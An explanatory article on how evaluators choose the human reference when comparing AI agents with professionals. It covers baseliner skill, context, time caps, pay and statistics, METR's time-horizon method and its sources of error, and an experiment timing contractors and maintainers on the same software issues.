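# Choosing the reference human when AI agents are compared with professionals

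## What a reference human is, and the choices it involves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands, checking the results and trying again. Researchers and companies often describe an agent's ability by comparing it with people, saying that it works "at human level" or "outperforms experts". Readers rely on such phrases to judge whether the agent could do a job, speed up research or help someone do harm.

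The reference human is the person or group, working under stated conditions, with whom evaluators compare an agent. To measure the reference human's performance, evaluators usually give people the same tasks as the agent. The measured performance is the human baseline, and the people they recruit to do the tasks, usually for pay, are baseliners. Changing the reference human can change whether the same agent is rated better or worse than human.

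### The contractor and the maintainer

In an invented example, a software project has a bug. A contractor who programs well but has never seen the project needs six hours to fix it, and spends most of that time working out how the code fits together. The project's maintainer, a developer who is responsible for the project and decides which changes to accept, knows the code well and fixes the same bug in 30 minutes. An AI agent produces a fix in 40 minutes, and a person then spends 30 minutes reviewing it, so the fix is ready after 70 minutes.

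On the same bug, the agent is about five times as fast as the contractor but takes more than twice as long as the maintainer.

The result also depends on whose time is counted. If the agent runs while everyone does something else, the only human time it requires is the 30-minute review. That replaces six hours of the contractor's work, a twelvefold reduction, but saves the maintainer no time. A maintainer would presumably want to review the contractor's fix too, so an evaluator who adds review time only to the agent's total is comparing a reviewed change with an unreviewed one.

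The contractor may be just as good a programmer as the maintainer, and could be the faster of the two on a project that only the contractor knows. They differ here in context, which is knowledge of a particular project, such as its code, history, conventions and colleagues.

### Six choices

A full description of a reference human covers general skill, context, the time limit, the tools allowed, motivation and pay, and the statistic used to combine many people's results into one number.

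General skill runs from novice through typical professional and expert to the best person in the field, and evaluators have used very different points on that range. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recruited biologists who had two years of Python programming and either a doctorate in a field such as molecular or computational biology or equivalent industry experience. At the other end, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize, describes tests of 458 members of the general public. ARC-AGI-3 is the foundation's collection of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves.

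Context hardly matters for a puzzle that nobody has seen before, but it can matter a great deal in software. Two well-known measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, differ in how much context the people had. Many of the task times behind its "time horizon" came from hired contractors, while its 2025 randomized trial followed developers working on their own projects.

A time cap is the maximum working time allowed to a human or an agent in one attempt. Suppose three contractors would need 3, 6 and 15 hours to fix the invented bug, a mean of 8 hours. Under an eight-hour cap, the slowest one runs out of time, and the evaluator learns only that this person needed more than eight hours. If the evaluator drops the failed attempt, the mean falls to 4.5 hours and contractors look almost twice as fast as they are. The median stays at 6 hours with the cap, provided the failure is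 kept in the data as "more than eight hours". Real caps vary widely. The *ABC-Bench* baseliners had up to five hours for each task, whereas ARC Prize's testers got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes a game.

Evaluators must also choose which tools the reference human may use, above all whether to allow AI. The *ABC-Bench* evaluators told their baseliners not to use AI, and checked by taking screenshots of their work and comparing their answers with answers from AI models. Such a ban shows what people can do without AI. But working without AI is becoming less common, and an employer deciding whether to give a task to an agent may care more about how the agent compares with a professional who can use AI. The comparison can also favour the agent if it has tools that the humans lack. In one of ARC Prize's setups, the model could write and run its own code.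 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Pay affects how hard people try and what they try to do. *ABC-Bench* baseliners earned $200 for each task they finished, or $40 an hour if they used the full five hours. A flat fee for finishing gives little reason to spend a fourth or fifth hour improving an answer. ARC Prize paid a base fee of about $130 per session plus $5 for each game solved, so it rewarded success, but the bonus was small compared with the fee.

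The last choice is which statistic to use. The three contractors above have a mean of 8 hours, a median of 6 and a best time of 3, so an agent that needed 5 hours would be faster than the typical contractor but slower than the best one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the benchmark, uses three reference points for the number of moves a game takes: the fewest that anyone could need once they understand the game, the best first attempt, and a middling first attempt. Its "best first attempt" combines the lowest count on each level, whichever player achieved it, so possibly no single person played that well.

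ARC Prize originally scored AI systems against the second-best human on each level and later switched to the median player. It made the change because, in at least one level, an unlucky early guess could put the lowest move count out of reach, however well the player did afterwards. Together with a second change to the scoring, the switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The median includes only people who completed the level. In one of the public games, two of the twelve people who tried it finished all six levels, so the median for the last level is based on those two alone. In September 2026, ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline represents members of the public who completed the level, which is a harder standard than the general public as a whole.

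### Conditions alone can change the verdict

Most comparisons vary several of these choices at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, varied only the conditions under which people answered. They asked people 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks in four ways. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and the question came either before or after it. People answered 67% correctly when they saw the image briefly and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look.

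Kang and colleagues also gave the questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen scored higher than the people who had only a glimpse, and six scored higher than the people who had the question and unlimited viewing time. So seven models were above or below human performance on the same questions, depending on the conditions the humans were given. Fixing software is very different from looking at pictures, so the effect may not be the same size there. But the conditions differed only in how long people could look and what they knew beforehand, which are similar to the time cap and context.

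*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and learn from the results, documents nearly every choice behind its reference human. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to the tasks, many from leading AI companies and universities. They paid each researcher to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, which provided a little of the context that someone already working on the problem would have. Humans and models were both limited to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours overall. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the experiments for both humans and models. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

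Compared with that standard, the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn note that the figure depends on their tasks, computing budget, coding agent and the skill of their baseliners. A "best attempt" baseline also gets harder to match as evaluators recruit more people, because each extra attempt at a task can raise the best score but never lower it.

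### Two definitions from one company

Attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, also raise the question of whom to compare the system with. Google DeepMind researchers have published two sharply different answers, although Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier definitions left open "which people?" a system had to match. They rank systems against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th, an "Exceptional" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate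 and fluent in English. If most of the group could not do the task at all, matching its median would mean almost nothing. Morris and colleagues use several levels instead of a single threshold so that they can track progress and attach particular risks to particular stages.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They give a reason for each half of that description. They want to capture the full range of human ability, which calls for a wide sample. They also want results that bear on real situations, and those draw on knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling. People and AI systems would get the same instructions and the same tools, and a system's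 score would be the share of the sample it outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning. (*A Definition of AGI* (2025) picks yet another reference human, "a well-educated adult".)

The two groups give very different answers for programming. Suppose one adult in twenty can program. A system that only just matches the weakest of them outperforms 95% of a representative sample, but it ranks at the bottom among adults with the skill. Burnell and colleagues would not use their sample to decide whether a system is ready for a programming job, and they call for separate tests on the actual work before deployment. Their sample suits broad faculties that nearly everyone has to some degree. A group restricted to skilled adults is the better starting point for comparing agents with professionals, but it doesn't settle whom to use as the reference in the invented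 bug example, because the contractor and the maintainer both belong to that group.

The reference human is more settled in driving than in software work. Drivers have to pass a licence test, which sets an official minimum, and governments collect figures on crashes and distances travelled, so an evaluator can compare a self-driving car's crash rate with that of the whole driving population. Evaluators still have to decide which tools the human driver has. Morris and colleagues point out that a person driving without any modern safety technology would be a less informative comparison, because the realistic alternative to a self-driving car includes some of it. Most programmers, by contrast, need no licence, nobody collects error rates for programmers as a population, and an hour's work on one project has no fixed relation to an hour's work on another. Evaluators of software work therefore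 have to construct their own reference human each time, and readers need to know how they did so to judge the result.

### What evaluators should disclose

The most detailed list of what to disclose comes from biosecurity, where a company may argue that its model is safe by comparing it with experts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for the reports AI companies publish about their models' dangerous capabilities. The standard covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though they expect much of it to suit other fields.

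McCaslin and colleagues ask companies that use a human baseline to report at least the number of participants, their qualifications, summary statistics of their performance, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full marks, a company must also explain how it recruited people, how uncertain the results are, why it chose those statistics, how the human test differed from the AI test, what motivated the participants and how long they actually spent on a typical question. The company's own report should include all of this even if someone else collected the baseline. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Motivation and time matter because people who are rushed or bored produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more capable, and more dangerous, than it is.

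Much of this draws on a 2025 review of human baselines in AI evaluation by Wei and colleagues, which includes guidance on conducting and reporting them. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the review found reports that put a model "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Samples were often so small that the baselines were noisy, and some evaluators had shortened the human version of a test to save money, which made the human scores less comparable with the model's. Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to calculate in advance how many participants they need, watch for bias in recruitment, set sensible time limits and incentives, and report uncertainty for human scores as well as model scores.

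An audit by Kang and colleagues shows how much information is missing in practice. Of 101 papers introducing benchmarks of questions about images, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues stress that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody can now tell. For one benchmark, the published human score is 99%, but their own participants reached 61% on a sample of its questions under the most favourable conditions. Without a full protocol to consult, there is no way to find out why the scores differ.

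Company reports have had similar gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' published scores and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison was still uneven, because the experts had answered a harder version of the questions on one test.

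STREAM has no item for context. This is a small omission for exam-style biology questions, which involve no particular project for a participant to know. In software, however, an evaluator using the same list could fully report a baseliner's degrees, years of experience, hourly pay and time limit without saying whether that person had seen the code before.

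## METR's time horizon: tasks timed by hired contractors

In METR's best-known measurement, the reference human is a skilled professional who comes to each task with little or no context. METR pays such people to work on software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take these people two hours.

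The two hours are human working time, not the agent's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called this measurement "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Some readers use it to estimate the level, meaning how big a job an agent can handle today, and others use it to estimate the trend, meaning how fast that size is growing. The choice of reference human greatly affects the level but usually has much less effect on the trend.

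### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a suite of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour problems from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The other 66 were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, short enough to measure weak early models.

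One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task involves a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to speed up, by a factor of 30, a tool for testing trading strategies. Software scores every attempt.

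METR then calculates one human time per task by taking the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

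Each agent tries each task about eight times in the original paper, and six times according to METR's current page. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On the HCAST tasks, the agent has to reach the same target score the baseliners were aiming for.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the agent's record of successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the value of β. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

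Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of log h − log t. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as three.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or h/4 when β is 1. In the original data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For an employer who can tolerate only one failure in five, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon is therefore suited to tasks that take a person up to 20 to 30 minutes.

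An agent's 50 per cent horizon depends as much on which tasks it can do as on chance, and its odds on most individual tasks aren't even. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. The line implied that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

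### Who the baseliners were

The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and the software engineers had more than the others. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as possible.

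The contractors are probably stronger than the median programmer, but Kwa expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on tasks that take a few seconds, and in 286 of 558 (51%) on the longer tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench.

Researchers estimated how long a person would need for the 21 tasks that had no human baseline. Estimates became more common after METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

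METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for "someone with low or no prior context (like a new hire or freelance contractor)". It made the tasks self-contained so that neither the human nor the agent would need to know a project's history. Professionals do have this knowledge in their day jobs, so METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work. By METR's own account, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do eight hours of an established employee's work.

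METR would therefore count the invented bug as a six-hour task, because the contractor took six hours to fix it, even though the maintainer would take 30 minutes. An agent that reliably fixed such bugs would be rated as able to do six-hour tasks.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If METR had hired people who took exactly twice as long on every task, every agent's time horizon would double. Each human time t in the formula would double, while the agents' successes and failures would stay the same. Doubling the horizon h as well would leave the ratio t/h unchanged, so the curve would fit exactly as well as before.

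The same holds for any constant c. Multiplying all the human times by c multiplies each agent's horizon h by c, which adds log c to log h. Every point on the trend plot moves up by the same distance, so the line keeps its slope. If three models released four months apart had horizons of one, two and four hours, baseliners who took twice as long would give them horizons of two, four and eight hours, and the doubling time would still be four months.

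One can doubt every individual time horizon and still believe the trend. If maintainers were faster than contractors by the same factor on every task, using maintainers as the reference would divide every horizon by that factor and leave the growth rate unchanged.

A percentage error that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose METR times one-hour tasks correctly but records ten-hour tasks as 20 hours. An agent whose true horizon rises from one hour to ten then appears to go from one hour to 20. That is 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3 over the same number of months, so a true doubling time of four months looks like about three. More generally, if a task that takes time t is recorded as a × t^γ, an agent with true horizon h has a recorded horizon whose logarithm is log a + γ × log h. The constant a doesn't affect how fast this logarithm grows over time, but γ multiplies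 its growth rate, so the estimated doubling time is the true one divided by γ.

How much this matters depends on the range of task lengths the trend covers. From two seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. Doubling the top end adds one more, which shortens the doubling time by only about 8%. Kwa argues similarly in METR's January note that the tasks span such a wide range of lengths that even errors correlated with length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. But Kwa also passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025, when models were completing those tasks.

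The choice of reference human can cause this kind of error. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real fixes to large open-source projects, and its time labels are for someone who already knows the project well. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They tentatively suggest that the labels understate a contractor's time most on the easy fixes.

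In an invented example, an easy fix takes a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor an hour, because the contractor has to learn the code first. A hard fix takes the maintainer 4 hours and the contractor 6. If an agent advances from the easy fix to the hard one, its time horizon doubles 2.6 times in contractor time and 5.6 times in maintainer time. The same progress therefore gives a doubling time less than half as long when the maintainer is the reference. The choice of human leaves the trend unchanged only if the ratio between the two groups' times stays constant.

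### When the baseliner fails

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times. Suppose three baseliners try a task. One finishes in 4 hours, another in 6, and the third gives up after 8. METR takes the geometric mean of 4 and 6, which is 4.9 hours. Counting the failure as an eight-hour success would give 5.8 hours, which still seems too low, since the third person hadn't finished after 8.

Survival analysis can handle such data. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their survival times are known only to be longer than the study. Here, it finds the task length that best explains two finishing times and one "more than 8 hours". If baseliners' times vary as much as METR has estimated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the answer is about 7 hours, 43% above the figure METR would use.

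The effect on the real data seems to be of the same order. In late November, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) posted a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

Kwa agrees about the direction of the correction, and explains that METR left the failures out because baseliners often failed for reasons that weren't relevant. Recording a failure as "more than 8 hours" is fair if the person ran out of time, but not if they misread an instruction and handed in the wrong thing, since they may have needed no longer than the others. If many of the failures were like this, a correction of 28 to 47% is too large. Leaving out all the failures surely corrects too little, since at least some people must have failed because the task was hard.

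METR also counts an agent's failures against it but drops human failures from the data. It estimates that if the same curve were fitted to the baseliners' successes and failures, as though they were another AI model, their 50% horizon would be only about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this estimate implies that OpenAI's o3 had overtaken a pool of skilled professionals by the spring of 2025.

METR considers that human figure artificially low, and the failures unrelated to ability are a good reason to agree. A contractor who abandons a ten-hour task after two hours has shown very little about whether he or she could have done it, because the contractor may have left for other work, which is rarely why an agent stops early.

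A rival proposal would keep the human failures and compare success rates at each task length. If baseliners complete 40% of eight-hour tasks and an agent completes 45%, the agent is ahead at that length, even though its 50% horizon is below eight hours. This avoids treating the humans as infallible. But the human success rate at each length would depend on the time cap, the pay and how readily people gave up, all of which matter less when only successful times count. Nguyen and Fithian also report that each task typically has about four human attempts, which is few for estimating a success rate.

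### How much the human times vary

Completion times vary widely even among people who succeed at the same task. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry compared baseliners who had finished the same tasks and estimated that 80% of their times lie within a factor of about three of the task's underlying length. Researchers' estimates of task length were noisier, with 80% falling within a factor of four.

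Random errors like these don't average out for the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number that METR overestimated. One slow baseliner can lead METR to record a five-hour task as 15 hours, and a strong agent that solves it then gets credit for 15 hours.

Barry tried to estimate the effect by adding extra random errors to the human times, measuring how far the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to data with no errors. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, this cut the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry's rough estimate for the leading models was a 30% reduction, with anything from 0 to 60% possible. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

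Barry's correction hardly changed the time horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. So this is another error that grows with task length, and it would make the most recent progress look somewhat faster than it was.

The 50% horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it drops below 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

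Barry still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's published confidence intervals already include this uncertainty, but not the errors in human times.

When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, the confidence intervals on horizons became 14% wider, a modest change given that they already span a factor of several. A larger error would arise if METR's entire pool were slower or faster than the intended reference human by as much as one person typically differs from another. Every horizon would then be off by a factor of 2.3, so a model with a measured horizon of ten hours would really have one of about four hours, or 23. Timing more attempts by the same sort of people wouldn't reveal this error.

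Doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. The formula gives reason to expect this when errors affect all task lengths alike, and the result is good evidence that the failed attempts in particular don't distort the trend much.

No one has yet tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an average baseliner would need, and progress measured against a consistent reference human would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

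### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

The method also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, requiring only that longer tasks not become easier.

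The result was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. So an increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's plot.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by setting aside groups of related tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the groups they had set aside. Their versions beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models of roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier points in the trend more than the latest ones.

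Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI an ability score that isn't in units of time. After simple rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore work better as a general score for software ability than as literal lengths of human work. If so, claims about how models rank and improve are better supported than claims such as "this agent can do what takes a person 12 minutes".

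Human time is a worse guide in some other fields. METR's January note describes follow-up work in which horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Finding a button takes a person so little effort that it barely affects the human time, but it may be the hardest part of the task for a model with weak vision.

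### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

By early 2026 the leading models had solved most of the tasks in the suite. The enlarged version, Time Horizon 1.1, somewhat eased the shortage of unsolved tasks, and also showed how much the trend depends on the tasks chosen. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

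In March, shortly after joining METR's staff, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. METR estimated that only 19 of the tasks took people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of these at least once. METR had also guessed human times more often for long tasks than for short ones. In May, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

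In November 2026 METR published an update with new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, describes these as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

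Human completion times get harder to measure as tasks get longer. If half of attempts succeed, getting four successes on a 40-hour task would take about eight attempts. That is about 320 hours of skilled work to establish the human time for one task, assuming failed attempts last as long as successful ones. Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix.

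If the lengths of the longest tasks come mainly from estimates, agents on those tasks are compared partly with an expert's guess at how long a competent newcomer would need. On the older tasks, such estimates were often wrong by a factor of two or more. A 30-hour horizon on tasks timed this way would be strong evidence that an agent can complete tasks METR expects to take a person several working days, but weaker evidence that the horizon is 30 hours rather than 15 or 60.

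The update also includes open-ended work for which a time horizon makes little sense. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers judged them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The researchers' standard is much closer to a maintainer's than a contractor's, because they know what their organisation needs and what it has already tried.

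Timing a single person may not work for still longer projects. Cotra points out that one person can't usefully share an hour of debugging with five colleagues, because each step depends on the one before. But a month of software work often splits into parts that several people can do at once. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has therefore proposed replacing the individual reference human with a large team, and measuring difficulty by the calendar time the team would need. A project that takes one contractor six months and a well-organised team three weeks would then count as a three-week task.

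## The same software issues given to contractors and to maintainers

METR also timed contractors and maintainers on the same work in a small experiment, described in an appendix to Kwa and colleagues' time-horizon paper. METR used five recent issues (written requests for changes, such as bug reports) from one of its own code repositories. Judging by the file names, this repository held the code for METR's time-horizon analysis. METR's staff needed to resolve the issues anyway, and the AI models had not seen the solutions in training.

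One of the five issues contained two unrelated pieces of work, so there were six tasks. METR recorded how long its maintainers took, and gave the same tasks to outside contractors and to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Maintainers marked the solutions by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant that they could merge the change (add it to the project) as it stood, and 0.75 meant that they could merge it despite small quibbles. A score of 0.25 meant that the solution needed minor changes first, and 0 meant that it was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

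| Task | Maintainer | Contractor (score) | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: crash in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8: reweighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
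| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11: comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns give each agent's average score over 5 to 12 attempts.

Contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the four tasks where both were timed. The low end is uncertain because the contractor's 113 minutes of work wasn't mergeable, and a finished fix would have taken longer. Without that attempt, the range is 14 to 18.6. The high end is also uncertain because it depends on very short maintainer times. If the maintainer's five minutes on Issue 1 were really seven, the ratio would fall from 16 to 12. The contractor on the second part of Issue 9 also worked on a slightly different version of the task.

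### Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted

On METR's main tasks, the horizons were about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1. The next table shows the results predicted from these horizons and METR's success curve for the four tasks with both contractor and maintainer times. The predictions use a slope β of 1, which is close to what METR's 80% horizons imply.

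| Agent | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The contractors' times come much closer for all three agents. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the results with success rates on their main tasks. They suggest that time horizons may correspond better to the work of a person with little context.

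But contractor times did not predict which issues an agent would solve. On the four tasks in the comparison, o1 scored at least 0.85 on two and zero on the others, whereas the curve gave it roughly a one-in-three chance on each. With so few tasks, one result can substantially change the average. If o1 had always succeeded on Issue 11, its average would have been 68%, closer to the prediction from the maintainers' times. Issue 10 somewhat reduces this concern, because a maintainer resolved it in 20 minutes, which would give o1 about a 66% chance, yet all three agents scored zero in every attempt.

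Stricter marking might also explain the low scores. METR scores its main tasks with software, but people judged these solutions, and METR later found that agents do substantially worse when graded on overall quality than when graded by an automatic check. Stricter marking could explain a 0.25 on a nearly finished fix, but it doesn't explain the many zeros well, because the maintainers reserved zeros for solutions that needed fundamental rework.

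### Where the contractors' extra time went

Judging by the examples Kwa and colleagues give, the contractors could have spent much of their time getting to know the project, though the paper doesn't break that time down by activity. A contractor has to get the project running and read enough of the code to understand what the relevant part does. A maintainer who remembers earlier bugs can guess the cause of a new one, and one who knows the code can go straight to the right file.

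Issue 11 asked only for simple comments in ten files. Someone who already knows what each file does can write them in less than five minutes, but a newcomer has to read the files first and guess what style of comment the maintainers like. The contractor's solution was mergeable, with quibbles.

Finding out what the maintainers want can also take time. The description of Issue 8 is a title and one sentence, which states that the bootstrapping procedure "does not reweight runs". Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on random resamples of the data. The issue does not explain which weights to use or where to apply them in the calculation. A maintainer may know this from discussions with colleagues. Knowing the organisation's priorities also helps a maintainer decide whether a quick patch is enough.

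Some of the delay had little to do with the project. According to Kwa and colleagues, contractors asked questions like "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a widely available tool for managing data and the steps that process it, so someone who had used it elsewhere would have known the answer without seeing METR's code. The gap therefore reflects some difference in general skill as well as context, and a contractor with a better-matched background would probably have narrowed it.

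The agents had nearly the opposite problem. They consistently knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. Contractor time predicted the agents' average success fairly well, but the reasons agents failed were partly different from the reasons contractors were slow. A new model that navigates large projects better could therefore do much better on these issues, even though contractors would take just as long.

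### Albanie's onboarding argument

Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher who commented on the paper online, rounds the gap to tenfold and attributes most of it to onboarding, the time it takes to learn a project. Maintainers already knew the project when METR started timing them, while contractors had to learn it during the task.

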